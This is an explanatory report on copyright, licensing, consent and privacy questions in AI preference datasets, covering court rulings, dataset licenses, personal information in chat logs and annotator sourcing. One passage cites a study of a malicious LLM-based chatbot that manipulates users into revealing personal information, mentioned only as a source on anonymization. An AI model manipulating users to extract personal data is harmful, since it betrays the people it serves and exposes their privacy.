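The report is an agency's reading of the law, and courts can disagree with it, but they have agreed on the basic rule. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register an artwork made by his "Creativity Machine". Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain* explains that he named the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to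 Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, which left the ruling in place. Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI's Authorship Question* points out that this was not a decision on the merits, and the Court could still take up the question in another case.

Thaler listed the machine as the sole author, so the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute to qualify as one. The uncertain cases in a preference dataset are therefore responses that a person edited or wrote with a model. Researchers who send prompts to a pool of models and publish the answers unedited have a very weak claim to authorship of those answers.

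### Britain and the European Union

When a computer-generated work has no human author, section 9(3) of the United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. For generative AI, RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* takes this to mean, in most cases, the person who entered the prompt.

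That reading works for UltraFeedback, whose creators both chose the prompts and ran the models. It is harder to apply to the Chatbot Arena conversations, because members of the public typed the prompts, LMSYS ran the site, and other companies supplied the models. Each could claim to have made the necessary arrangements.

It is also doubtful how much section 9(3) protects. British law separately requires a work to be original, and courts now look for an author's own creative choices, which are hard to find in a work without a human author. Some respondents to a government consultation pointed out this contradiction, according to *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*.

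The UK may remove section 9(3). SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* explains that the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) sees minimal evidence that anyone actively uses the protection and proposes to remove it unless evidence of its value emerges. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) adds that ministers deferred the decision while they monitor the provision's use, so it remains in force. Copyright is territorial, so a company that trains a model in London may need permission for a response that it could use freely in California.

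The European Union's database right protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents, and it can apply where copyright does not. It lasts 15 years. Only makers based in the EU qualify, so the right does not cover most American datasets.

The EU's highest court narrowed the right further in 2004, in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill*, a dispute over lists of runners in horse races. The maker must have invested in finding, collecting or checking existing data, and money spent on creating data does not count. A European team that pays a vendor for 200,000 new responses has paid to create data, and paying annotators to rank them looks like creation too, since the rankings are new. Gathering and cleaning prompts from a dozen older sources is the kind of work that counts. Even then, the EU's exception for data mining probably lets a developer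 with lawful access copy the database for training, unless the maker has expressly reserved that use.

### Who owns each layer

| Layer | Copyright in the United States | Who could license it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written prompt | Yes, if original enough | The writer, or a client who acquired the rights |
| Model response | No, apart from any human text that survives in it | Nobody, or the owner of the surviving text |
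| Human choice between two responses | Almost certainly not | Nobody |
| Human's written explanation | Yes, if original enough | The annotator, or a client or employer with the rights |
| Judge model's written critique | No, as for a response | Nobody |
| Selection and arrangement | Yes, if creative, but the protection is narrow | The compiler |

The first row has become more important since September 2026, when the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The court held that copyright protects headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters editors write for its legal database, Westlaw. The editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters and generally follow the wording of the court opinion, but the court still found a "creative spark" in them. If a headnote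 qualifies for copyright, a three-sentence prompt that a worker wrote from scratch may well qualify too.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court for misapplying merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Merger still matters for the simplest prompts. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset that Mahari and colleagues use as an example, includes the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", which can be asked in few other ways. SQuAD has more than 100,000 such questions, and its creators have a better claim to the collection than to any single question.

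Scores are harder to classify than bare choices. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit protected the wholesale prices in a coin dealers' guide because the publisher had used judgment to estimate each one. A worker who rates a response four out of five for helpfulness also uses judgment. But in 2007 the Second Circuit declined to protect a futures exchange's settlement prices, partly under the merger doctrine, and a five-point scale leaves even less room for expression than a price does.

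Under the authorship rule, nobody in the United States owns GPT-4's written critiques in UltraFeedback, even though they are the most essay-like text in the dataset, but a paid annotator's two-sentence explanation could be copyrighted. If the annotator's agreement did not transfer the rights, the dataset's publisher may need her permission to include it.

The compiler's claim covers only creative choices. Drawing four models at random for each prompt is not a creative choice, and neither is including every question in a benchmark. Deciding which six sources to combine and what to filter out might be creative. Someone who copies the whole file copies those decisions too, but a developer who extracts one model's responses and mixes them with other data may copy nothing the compiler owns.

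### What the license covers

UltraFeedback's MIT license gives an American user permission to use the compilation and anything its creators wrote themselves, such as their instructions to GPT-4. The user needs no copyright permission from the creators for the responses, because the creators hold no copyright in them. If a response repeats a page of a novel, the novelist still owns the copyright in that page, even though no one owns the rest of the response.

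Creative Commons licenses place no conditions on uses that would be lawful without the license. If the model outputs in LMSYS's Chatbot Arena conversations have no copyright, a company in the United States can train a commercial model on them without breaching the dataset's non-commercial condition. It would still have to consider any contracts it had signed.

The label still gives users a reason to think the publisher will not sue over the unprotected layers, and it covers any rights the publisher may hold in them in countries such as the United Kingdom. CC BY 4.0 is safer than MIT for European data because it expressly licenses the database right, which MIT does not mention.

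A vendor cannot create copyright in a response by transferring ownership to its customer. OpenAI and Anthropic assign customers their rights in outputs "if any", which means they transfer whatever rights they have without promising that they have any. If a response has no copyright, the customer receives no copyright to license to others or enforce against someone who copies the response.

The vendor probably has no copyright interest in the outputs in the United States either, so it would have to rely on its contract. Mahari and colleagues note that American law sometimes holds people liable for helping others infringe, but that using this against a dataset's publisher would depend mainly on whether OpenAI has a copyright interest in its outputs.

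### Can a contract restrict text that nobody owns?

Some lawyers argue that federal law overrides such contracts. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy, in the kinds of works that copyright covers. Congress left facts, ideas and unoriginal text free for everyone to use. A company that could forbid copying them through its terms of service would have given itself a copyright that Congress withheld.

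The standard reply is that a contract claim requires something extra, a promise that the defendant made and broke. Most federal appeals courts have accepted this argument since *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*.

The New York appeals court took the opposite side in 2022, in *ML Genius Holdings v. Google*. Genius, a song lyrics website, did not own the lyrics, but its terms barred visitors from copying them for commercial use. Genius hid a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its transcriptions and found it in Google's search results. This early text watermark was good evidence of copying, but the court dismissed the contract claim because the promise not to copy merely duplicated copyright. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

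A federal judge in California, William Alsup, reached a similar result in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). The social network X had sued a company that collected and sold public posts. Alsup reasoned that because X's users own the copyright in their posts, enforcing X's ban on scraping would give X a power to exclude others that Congress had not granted it.

*Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* supports enforcing license terms as contracts. The Conservancy, a nonprofit that had bought Vizio televisions, argued that an open-source license obliged Vizio to supply the source code of their software. In 2022 another federal judge in California sent the case back to state court because the promise to supply the code went beyond copyright, which gives nobody a right to receive source code.

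A vendor's ban on training competing models falls between these cases. Like Genius and X, the vendor wants to control text that it does not own. But its customers may copy, print and sell the responses. They promise only that they won't use the text to train competing models, and copyright includes no general right to stop a competitor from developing a product. That makes the ban look more like an ordinary business promise than the one in *Genius*. The customer can argue in response that training requires copying the text, and that the ban's whole effect is to stop others from building on it.

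The lack of a human author might help the vendor. Section 301 applies to works of authorship, and courts have extended it to unprotected facts inside human-written works, but it is less clear that it applies to text with no author. If it does not, a customer would have to rely on the broader argument in *X Corp.*, that the contract conflicts with the purpose of copyright law. A vendor's claim against a customer who accepted its terms would probably survive. The case for overriding the terms would be strongest if a vendor tried to enforce them against people who never accepted them, because the ban would then operate much like a copyright.

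### Does training on a dataset need a license?

Training copies the data onto the developer's computers. The developer needs a license for that only if someone owns the data and no exception applies. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, concludes that if outputs have no copyright, training another model on them is not infringement under traditional doctrine. Karim also says that distillation copies behavior rather than text, which is not quite right for a published dataset, since the developer copies the responses word for word. In the United States, that copying doesn't infringe copyright when no one owns the text.

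For the human-written parts, the question is whether training on them is fair use. Mahari and colleagues expect that defense to be weaker for data made for training, because it depends partly on whether the new use shares the "expressive purpose" of the original, and a developer who trains on annotators' prompts and explanations uses them as intended. Their argument is consistent with the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, which treated a commercial use with substantially the same purpose as the original as weighing against fair use.

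The argument had little case law behind it in 2023. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* is now the best test of it, partly because its training data was built much like a preference dataset. ROSS, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages that they graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save time, they based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The trial court found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 of these headnotes, so the infringing material was in the questions, which in effect served as the prompts.

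ROSS pointed out that its users never saw the headnotes, but the Third Circuit looked beyond the training step to the product's purpose, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and so did ROSS, which made its use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying". ROSS took only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this did not sway the court because each headnote is a complete work.

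ROSS did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying, which matters for companies that buy or outsource preference data. The court also noted that ROSS's staff had tried to get into Westlaw under false pretenses, which counted against the company to whatever extent good faith matters in fair use. A developer who knowingly ignores a dataset's license could face the same criticism.

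The court stressed that ROSS's system "was not a generative AI", meaning that it only returned existing passages. This matters because the main argument for companies such as OpenAI is that their models turn what they learn into new text. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists other differences: headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the generative AI lawsuits, and ROSS competed more directly with the owner of the material. Even so, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect an early test of the court's reasoning in the pending AI cases.

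Two California rulings from June 2025 show how far the generative argument can go. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but warned that the authors who sued had made the wrong arguments, and that training on books without permission would often be illegal if it flooded the market with competing works.

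| Case | What the developer copied | Why people made it | What the product does | Was training fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ROSS* (appeals court, 2026) | Headnotes | To help lawyers find law | Finds law | No |
| *Bartz* (trial court, 2025) | Books | For readers | Writes new text | Yes |
| *Kadrey* (trial court, 2025) | Books | For readers | Writes new text | Yes, on the evidence presented |
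| A preference dataset | Human-written prompts and explanations | To train assistants | Writes new text | No ruling found |

The generative argument is weaker for preference data than for novels. A model trained on preference data does write new text, like the models in the California cases. But the annotators' work was meant to produce such a model, so the new use has the same ultimate purpose as the original, as in *ROSS*.

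The rulings on market harm support the same conclusion. Both California judges refused to count the licensing fees that authors lost when Anthropic and Meta trained on their books. Any fair use deprives an owner of a fee the user might have paid, so counting that fee would assume that the use was not fair. The trial judge in *ROSS*, by contrast, held that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025). According to Brinsa, the appeals court found harm because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw.

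The circularity objection is much weaker when training is the only market for a work. A novelist can still sell her book to readers after a company trains on it, but a company that pays annotators to write 10,000 prompts and explanations has hardly any customers except model developers. For such datasets, the argument by Mahari and colleagues holds up even under the California judges' approach.

The argument applies to fewer cases than it first appears to, though. It requires copyright in the data, and model responses usually aren't copyrighted. Most open datasets are also free, so when a developer ignores a CC BY notice, the creator loses credit but not a sale. A creator has the best case if they wrote much of the text, released it for non-commercial use, and sell commercial licenses.

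Courts are still deciding the larger question of whether training on copyrighted text is fair use. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department told the New York court hearing the consolidated cases against OpenAI that such training is fair use and "exceedingly transformative". The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argued the opposite in October, citing the *Warhol* decision and a growing list of deals in which AI companies pay for content. A ruling for OpenAI would not settle the question for purpose-made data, because the works in those cases are mostly journalism and books.

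### Does share-alike reach the model?

Many of the license violations that Jewitt and colleagues counted depend on whether a share-alike condition carries over to a trained model. Under CC BY-SA 4.0, it does so only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Did the developer copy something that someone owns?
2. Did the developer need permission, because no exception such as fair use applied?
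3. Is the trained model an adaptation of the data?
4. Did the developer share the model itself with the public?

A company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells only access probably stops at the fourth question, whatever the answer to the third. The condition mainly affects developers who release their models openly.

The third question is unsettled. American law defines a derivative work as one based on an earlier work that someone has "recast, transformed, or adapted". In 2023 Chhabria dismissed a claim that Meta's models were derivative works, because he could not understand them as a recasting of the authors' books. In 2024 another judge in the same district let artists proceed with a claim that an image generator contained compressed copies of their pictures. The disagreement is partly about facts. A model stores numbers rather than sentences, but some models can reproduce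 long passages from their training data.

Within a week in November 2025, two European trial courts split on whether a model contains copies of its training data. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures used to train it. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics because the models could output the lyrics almost word for word. If courts adopt the Munich approach, the answer could differ from model to model, depending on what each has memorized.

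That would probably favor developers who use preference data. A reward model outputs scores, so it cannot reproduce the responses it was trained on. DPO steers a model away from the rejected responses, so the result is hard to describe as an adaptation of them. A model that has memorized the preferred responses is a more plausible adaptation, but in most recent datasets another model wrote those responses, so the developer can answer no to the first question.

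Non-commercial conditions apply to the copying that takes place during training, whether or not the resulting model is an adaptation. A company that trains a commercial model on annotators' explanations released under CC BY-NC therefore needs fair use or another exception, even if it can show that the model is not a derivative work. Fair use is likely to be weakest for data made specifically for training.

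## What is owed to the people whose words and judgments are in the data?

People should at least know beforehand that their words or judgments will be published in a dataset, and they should have a workable way to get them removed. A license guarantees neither. Of the five datasets compared here, OpenAssistant comes closest, while nobody asked the users of ShareGPT or Reddit. Even when people consent, filters miss some of their personal information, and a deletion rarely reaches every copy.

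### How five datasets got their human text

| Dataset | What people knew when they wrote | What the creators removed | Terms of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (public copy) | Their chat would have a link that others could open | Nothing, as far as its page shows | CC0 label chosen by an uploader |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS could release their chats | Personal information it found | Agreement that users accept before downloading |
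| WildChat | The creators would collect and publish their chats | Names, email addresses and similar details that software found | ODC-BY, after an earlier custom license |
| Stanford Human Preferences | They were posting or voting on Reddit | Edited posts, adult content, posts by deleted users | The creators' own notice |
| OpenAssistant | They were writing data to train an open assistant | Usernames | Apache-2.0 |

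LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat contain no preference judgments, but developers use them to make preference data. *WildFeedback* (2024), for example, builds on WildChat.

ShareGPT was a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a link. Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston launched it in December 2022 with the slogan "Share your wildest ChatGPT conversations with one click", according to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* (2022). ShareGPT's documentation described a public page for browsing conversations and an API that let programs read them. Someone who shared a chat to amuse a few friends therefore also made it available to anyone collecting training data. The Vicuna Team (2023) gathered about 70,000 conversations this way to train an early open chatbot, and had no plan to release them.

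Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes a public release of about 90,000 ChatGPT conversations, allegedly collected by an anonymous user of the message board 4chan. The card lists no curator. Its CC0 label waives all rights, but the uploader had no rights in other people's prompts. The uploader expected "little or no personal information" because ChatGPT warns users not to enter any, but did not check.

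LMSYS let visitors chat with 25 models for free and without registering if they accepted terms of use that allowed it to release their conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) describes the removal of conversations with personal information as "best efforts". LMSYS kept abusive and sexual material so that safety researchers could study it. The license forbids downloaders to pass the data on or try to identify users, and LMSYS can require downloaders to delete their copies.

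WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for the conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that users needed no account but had to consent twice. The creators kept each user's country and state and replaced the IP address with a hash, a code that is the same every time the address appears. Researchers can therefore link conversations that may come from one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) did this with 2.5 million conversations from the latest version, which runs to July 2025. Ai2, which hosts WildChat, first released it under a custom license that restricted some uses, then switched to ODC-BY in 2024. ODC-BY expressly does not cover privacy or data-protection rights in a database's contents.

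Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments and no model-written text. Its creators inferred from users' votes which comment in each pair readers preferred. They kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score, since earlier comments have more time to attract votes. According to Stanford's dataset card, the creators followed Reddit's API terms, under which users own their posts and Reddit grants a revocable license to copy and display them. About a tenth of the pairs come from forums where people ask about medical, legal or workplace problems. Each record includes the post's ID, which makes it easy to find the original post and its author's username. Reddit's later API terms, from June 2023, grant no right to train a model on users' posts without the rights holders' express permission.

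OpenAssistant's contributors had the clearest idea of what they were doing. More than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated messages for the German nonprofit LAION's project to build an open assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that, in a survey of 270 of them, more than 95% were glad to have contributed. The team recruited respondents through the project's Discord channel, so people who had regretted contributing and left were unlikely to answer.

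### Personal information left in chat logs

The best measurement of personal information in this kind of data comes from *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024). They sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, one per hashed address, and ran a commercial Microsoft detector for more than 20 kinds of identifying information. They checked the results by hand and dropped the categories with many errors. Although WildChat's creators had already filtered the data, the detector flagged something in more than 70% of queries. A sample of 1,000 ShareGPT conversations gave similar results, so the uploader's guess that the data contained "little or no personal information" was probably wrong.

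The 70% figure is much higher than the share of users whom a stranger could identify. Most of the flags were names of people or organizations, and many of the people were characters in stories. The detector also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. None of the strings flagged as bank account numbers were real account numbers, but most were access keys for online services, which can be just as damaging to publish. Email and home addresses were flagged less often, but almost all of those flags were correct, and many of the addresses belonged to real people. One conversation contained a real passport number.

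A search for names and numbers also misses much of what people would want to keep private. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-4 label the same conversations by topic and found that almost 15% mentioned something sensitive that isn't usually considered identifying information, such as drug use or sexual preferences. When they checked 20 flagged conversations for each topic they kept, GPT-4 was right 87% of the time on average. They did not check the unflagged conversations, so the true rate could be higher.

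Some details identify a person only in combination. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) considered publishing its participants' chats, to which they had consented. An address could be replaced with a placeholder, but a career history was hard to disguise. One participant had become an assistant professor in 2018, started a popular online course in 2020 and taken a leadership job in industry in 2023. Few people fit that description. Writing style may also identify people. *PromptPrint* (2026) treats the way people write prompts as a weak biometric and tests the idea on 1,034 WildChat users.

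The user's consent also doesn't cover other people mentioned in the conversation. Around half of WildChat's translation requests contained flagged information, perhaps because people paste in real letters and documents. One user pasted in a work email that named two other people and discussed a negotiated price. Those two people had no chance to consent to its publication.

### Whose preferences a model learns

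Suppose 80% of the judgments on some kind of question come from people who always prefer a blunt answer, and 20% from people who always prefer a gentle one. A reward model that fits these judgments scores the blunt answer ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher. A chatbot trained to maximize that score will tend to be blunt with everyone. With different annotators, the same method could produce a gentle chatbot, so a dataset's users need to know who the annotators were.

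Some research teams describe their annotators in detail. All the annotators in DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. The paper reports their age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and sexual orientation. About 81% were white, close to the share in England and Wales, but only 12% were 55 or older. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each participant's judgments to a profile. Its participants gave informed consent and were born in 75 countries, but the sample still skews white, Western and educated, and includes only English speakers.

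Dataset builders have less control over who takes part when they rely on volunteers or scraped text. Most respondents to OpenAssistant's survey were men, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male and Western. Zheng and colleagues describe LMSYS's users as mostly hobbyists and researchers. Paying annotators lets builders recruit a broader group but doesn't guarantee one, since about 20 workers produced most of HH-RLHF's early data.

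Dataset papers disclose less about pay. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 paper describes its contractor's policy of fair pay but gives no hourly rate. LMSYS cites an outside estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, but that figure does not show how much the workers received. Pay matters for fairness, and it can also affect the data. A worker who earns a fixed amount per comparison has a reason to choose quickly, perhaps by favoring the longer or more confident answer without checking it.

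The instructions given to annotators matter because the same click can mean opposite things. HH-RLHF's workers chose the more helpful response in some sessions and the more harmful one in others. Reddit's voters had no instructions. SHP's creators treat Reddit votes as a measure of helpfulness, but warn that the preferred comment may be less factual and that a visible high score attracts more votes.

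Using a judge model removes the need to recruit annotators but leaves open the question of whose preferences count. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this approach moves decisions from many contributors to the judge and whoever writes its prompt.

### What happens when someone withdraws

ShareGPT shows how little a shutdown can achieve once others have copied the data. Its developers ended access to the API, and the project's notice, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, describes it as unmaintained since 2024. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports that the extension had collected more than 400,000 conversations, and that 90,000 of them had become a public dataset before the API closed. A copy was still on Hugging Face in 2026, and many of the prompts remain in UltraFeedback. A user who now wants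 a conversation removed would have to find every copy and persuade each uploader to delete it.

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT's sharing feature. People who shared a conversation could tick a box to make it visible to search engines. Morris (2025) reported in August that OpenAI had dropped the option after journalists found thousands of conversations through Google. OpenAI also worked to remove them from search results. But the blog post *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to*, published on julian-b.xyz in 2025, showed that the Internet Archive still listed links to shared chats from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other services.

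Researchers use the same archive. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched it for links to shared conversations, then copied the text from each live page, collecting 142,808 conversations from five services. Deleting a link before the page was copied should have kept that conversation out of the dataset, but deleting it later does not remove the conversation. Users may also believe they have deleted links when they haven't, because turning off chat history leaves existing shared links in place, according to OpenAI's help page.

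A larger collection from September 2026, Hugging Face's *sharetrawl*, has one of the more careful removal procedures. Its maintainers approve each download by hand. After a removal request, they drop the conversation at the next weekly update and erase the dataset's older versions, which would still contain it. Downloaders agree to delete anything the maintainers tell them to. But to request removal, a person must first learn that the dataset exists, then post the conversation's link in a public discussion, which draws attention to the text they want to hide. Because sharetrawl includes ShareChat's data, a conversation removed from one may also remain in the other.

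Services without accounts, such as WildChat and LMSYS's website, cannot easily confirm that a person asking for deletion wrote the conversation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues designed ShareLM, a browser extension that avoids this problem by giving each contributor a random ID to quote in a deletion request. It also holds conversations on the user's computer for 24 hours so the user can delete them before anyone else has a copy. The designers warn that once the data is released, someone has very likely saved an old version.

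Corrections to a source also don't automatically reach datasets built from it. Mireshghallah and colleagues told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive examples they had found, and the maintainers removed more data. But Feuer and Hegde's *WildChat-50M* had extended WildChat with responses from more than 50 other models. A conversation deleted from WildChat stays in such a dataset until someone rebuilds it. A model already trained on the conversation doesn't change unless its developer retrains or modifies it.

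European law requires more than most of these maintainers provide. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many cases have their personal data erased even if it is already public. Whoever published it must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing copies, though the regulation makes an exception where erasure would seriously impair research. A maintainer who keeps a record of a dataset's downloaders can contact them, which is a good reason to prefer access agreements to anonymous downloads.

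### Is a public post or a notice enough?

Some researchers hold that people who publish text or accept a notice have already given the permission research needs. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), a dataset of simulated Wikipedia contributors, did not seek the real contributors' consent, on the grounds that Wikipedia's license and terms allow reuse and that asking so many people is infeasible. Yan and colleagues, whose ethics board approved their work, also argue on scientific grounds that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching, so chats that users shared afterward could be more authentic.

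Fairness between researchers and companies is also an argument against requiring much stricter consent from open projects. King, Klyman and colleagues examined the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats. Under a stricter requirement for open projects, these companies could keep learning from real conversations while almost nobody else could study them.

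The opposing view is that people agree to particular uses. Someone who answers a cooking question on Reddit expects other cooks to read it, and may object to a company training a chatbot on it. *Wiki-Talkie* concedes part of this in its ethics statement, noting that contributors may expect researchers to archive their comments but not to simulate them. Mireshghallah and colleagues relied mainly on WildChat partly because ShareGPT's users had not consented to the data collection.

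A notice may not help people who don't understand it. The programmer Simon Willison argued that users needed to know a good deal about how search engines work to understand OpenAI's checkbox, and that many ChatGPT users don't. When OpenAI withdrew the feature, it said there were too many ways for people to share things by accident, according to Search Engine Land. Those users had ticked a box that mentioned search engines, and a general clause about "releasing data" is probably even less likely to make someone think of model training.

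The claim that consent is infeasible is convincing only for text that already exists. WildChat gathered millions of conversations by asking people for consent before they typed. The educators and chatbot users in the 1,726 conversations of *EduWild* (2026) all gave informed consent to research use. A new project can therefore tell contributors in one plain sentence that it will publish their text and that others may train models on it.

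For older data, the risk depends on the content. Training on a Reddit answer about baking is unlikely to hurt its author, but training on a question about a medical condition could, especially if a post ID is attached. Researchers who only want to study conversations can avoid publishing the text. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), for example, released its labels and statistics without the messages. Publishers of preference datasets can't do this, because developers need the full text for training.

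## Can preference data be built without these conflicts, and at what cost?

A team can mostly avoid these conflicts in responses and judgments by getting them from paid annotators and freely licensed models. Reward models trained on such data do about as well as those trained on GPT-4's judgments. Prompts are harder to source, because the most realistic ones come from chat logs, and the people who wrote them may not have agreed to this use. Avoiding the conflicts also means paying annotators, doing extra engineering, and accepting thinner coverage of creative writing and less common languages.

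### Avoidance: HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

HelpSteer2, released under CC BY 4.0, contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. NVIDIA's own models wrote 86.2% of the responses, the open model Mixtral 7.9%, and human writers 5.9%. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses for helpfulness and four other qualities, with at least three annotators rating each response. NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, threw out about half the annotations to keep the ones that agreed.

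Deleting ChatGPT's text left gaps in the roughly 29% of records that are conversations with several turns, where the user's later messages respond to what ChatGPT said. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a 22-billion-parameter model to write replacement turns that fit the user's next message. In one conversation, the user asks how to calm an acquaintance who is resigning, then asks for a joke about people quitting their jobs. The model filled the gap with advice that included trying humor. For each gap, the model wrote 16 candidates, and three other models ranked them. A small team would probably drop the multi-turn conversations instead.

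NVIDIA tested its reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. A Llama 3 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 was right 88.8% of the time. The same model reached 79.1% with OpenAssistant's data and 73.9% with HH-RLHF. Reward models that other groups had trained on data from GPT-4 ranged from 75.3% to 90.8%, and the best of them had only 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA reached 92.0% by moving to a base model with 340 billion parameters. NVIDIA's models differ from the other groups' in size and training method as well as data, so we can't tell from these scores how avoiding GPT-4's data affected accuracy.

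The successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), allows a fairer comparison. It contains 40,476 preference comparisons, also under CC BY 4.0, from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators for the science subset needed a relevant degree, and those for the coding subset needed work experience in software. Annotators explained each choice in a sentence or two. The team trained the same Llama 3.3 70B model on this data and on three other datasets. Two of these, INF-ORM and Skywork, combine judgments by humans and language models, and the paper rates their commercial use as limited.

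| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part only | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, English parts only | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2 (preference version) | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork | 73.6% | 64.9% |

Both benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better response. The team switched to them partly because GPT-4 had labeled the correct answers to some RewardBench questions, which favors models trained on GPT-4's judgments.

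The paper reports a gain of about ten points over earlier reward models, but that figure uses the best part of HelpSteer3 for each benchmark. The whole dataset is more than four times as large as HelpSteer2, and training on it improves scores over HelpSteer2 by 1.2 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on the other. The more useful result for licensing is that both NVIDIA datasets outperform the two mixed ones, Skywork and INF-ORM. This is not a clean comparison of human annotators with GPT-4, because the mixed datasets draw partly on HelpSteer2 and the team did not retrain the model on UltraFeedback. It is still fairly good evidence that a reward model doesn't need GPT-4's judgments.

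Even NVIDIA could not avoid these conflicts entirely. The responses in HelpSteer3 came from 17 models that the team considered open to commercial use, but NVIDIA needed a contract with Mistral to release those from Codestral 22B and Mistral Large 2 under CC BY 4.0. Few university groups could negotiate such a contract. The prompts also inherit the problems of their sources. Over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, as do HelpSteer3's coding and multilingual prompts. HelpSteer3's general and science prompts come from WildChat, whose users had at least consented to publication.

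### Where human judgments stand in 2026

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's eight-stage recipe for training an open base model. The last stage, which taught the model to give concise, helpful and harmless answers, used only the prompts from a preference dataset, not its preferences. The candidates were HelpSteer3, HH-RLHF and a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons. The model wrote its own responses during training, and an open reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 scored them.

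HelpSteer3 worked poorly as a source of prompts. Its prompts were so varied and complex that the reward model could not score the answers reliably, and the trained model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. The team instead chose 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, and the model's win rate on a benchmark of hard prompts rose from 83.1% to 89.1%. The poor results with HelpSteer3 reflect the limits of the reward model at least as much as those of the dataset, which NVIDIA built for training reward models and not as a list of prompts.

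Amazon's approach avoids any conditions on the responses and judgments in HH-RLHF because it uses neither. But somebody's judgments still shaped the reward model, so a user who wants to know whose preferences the final model learned also has to trace the reward model's training data.

### Disclosure: Tulu 3 and Olmo 3

Ai2 took a different approach with the preference mixtures for Tulu 3, which include responses from models with quite different terms. These models include Mistral models under Apache-2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also judged the responses. The dataset pages give the license as ODC-BY, list the models that wrote the responses, and state that separate terms govern the output of third-party models.

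ODC-BY suits this approach because Ai2 doesn't have to claim that it can license what other companies' models wrote. When Ai2 moved its pretraining corpus, Dolma, to ODC-BY in 2024, it gave the more practical reason that researchers were using the data in ways it hadn't expected and needed a more flexible license.

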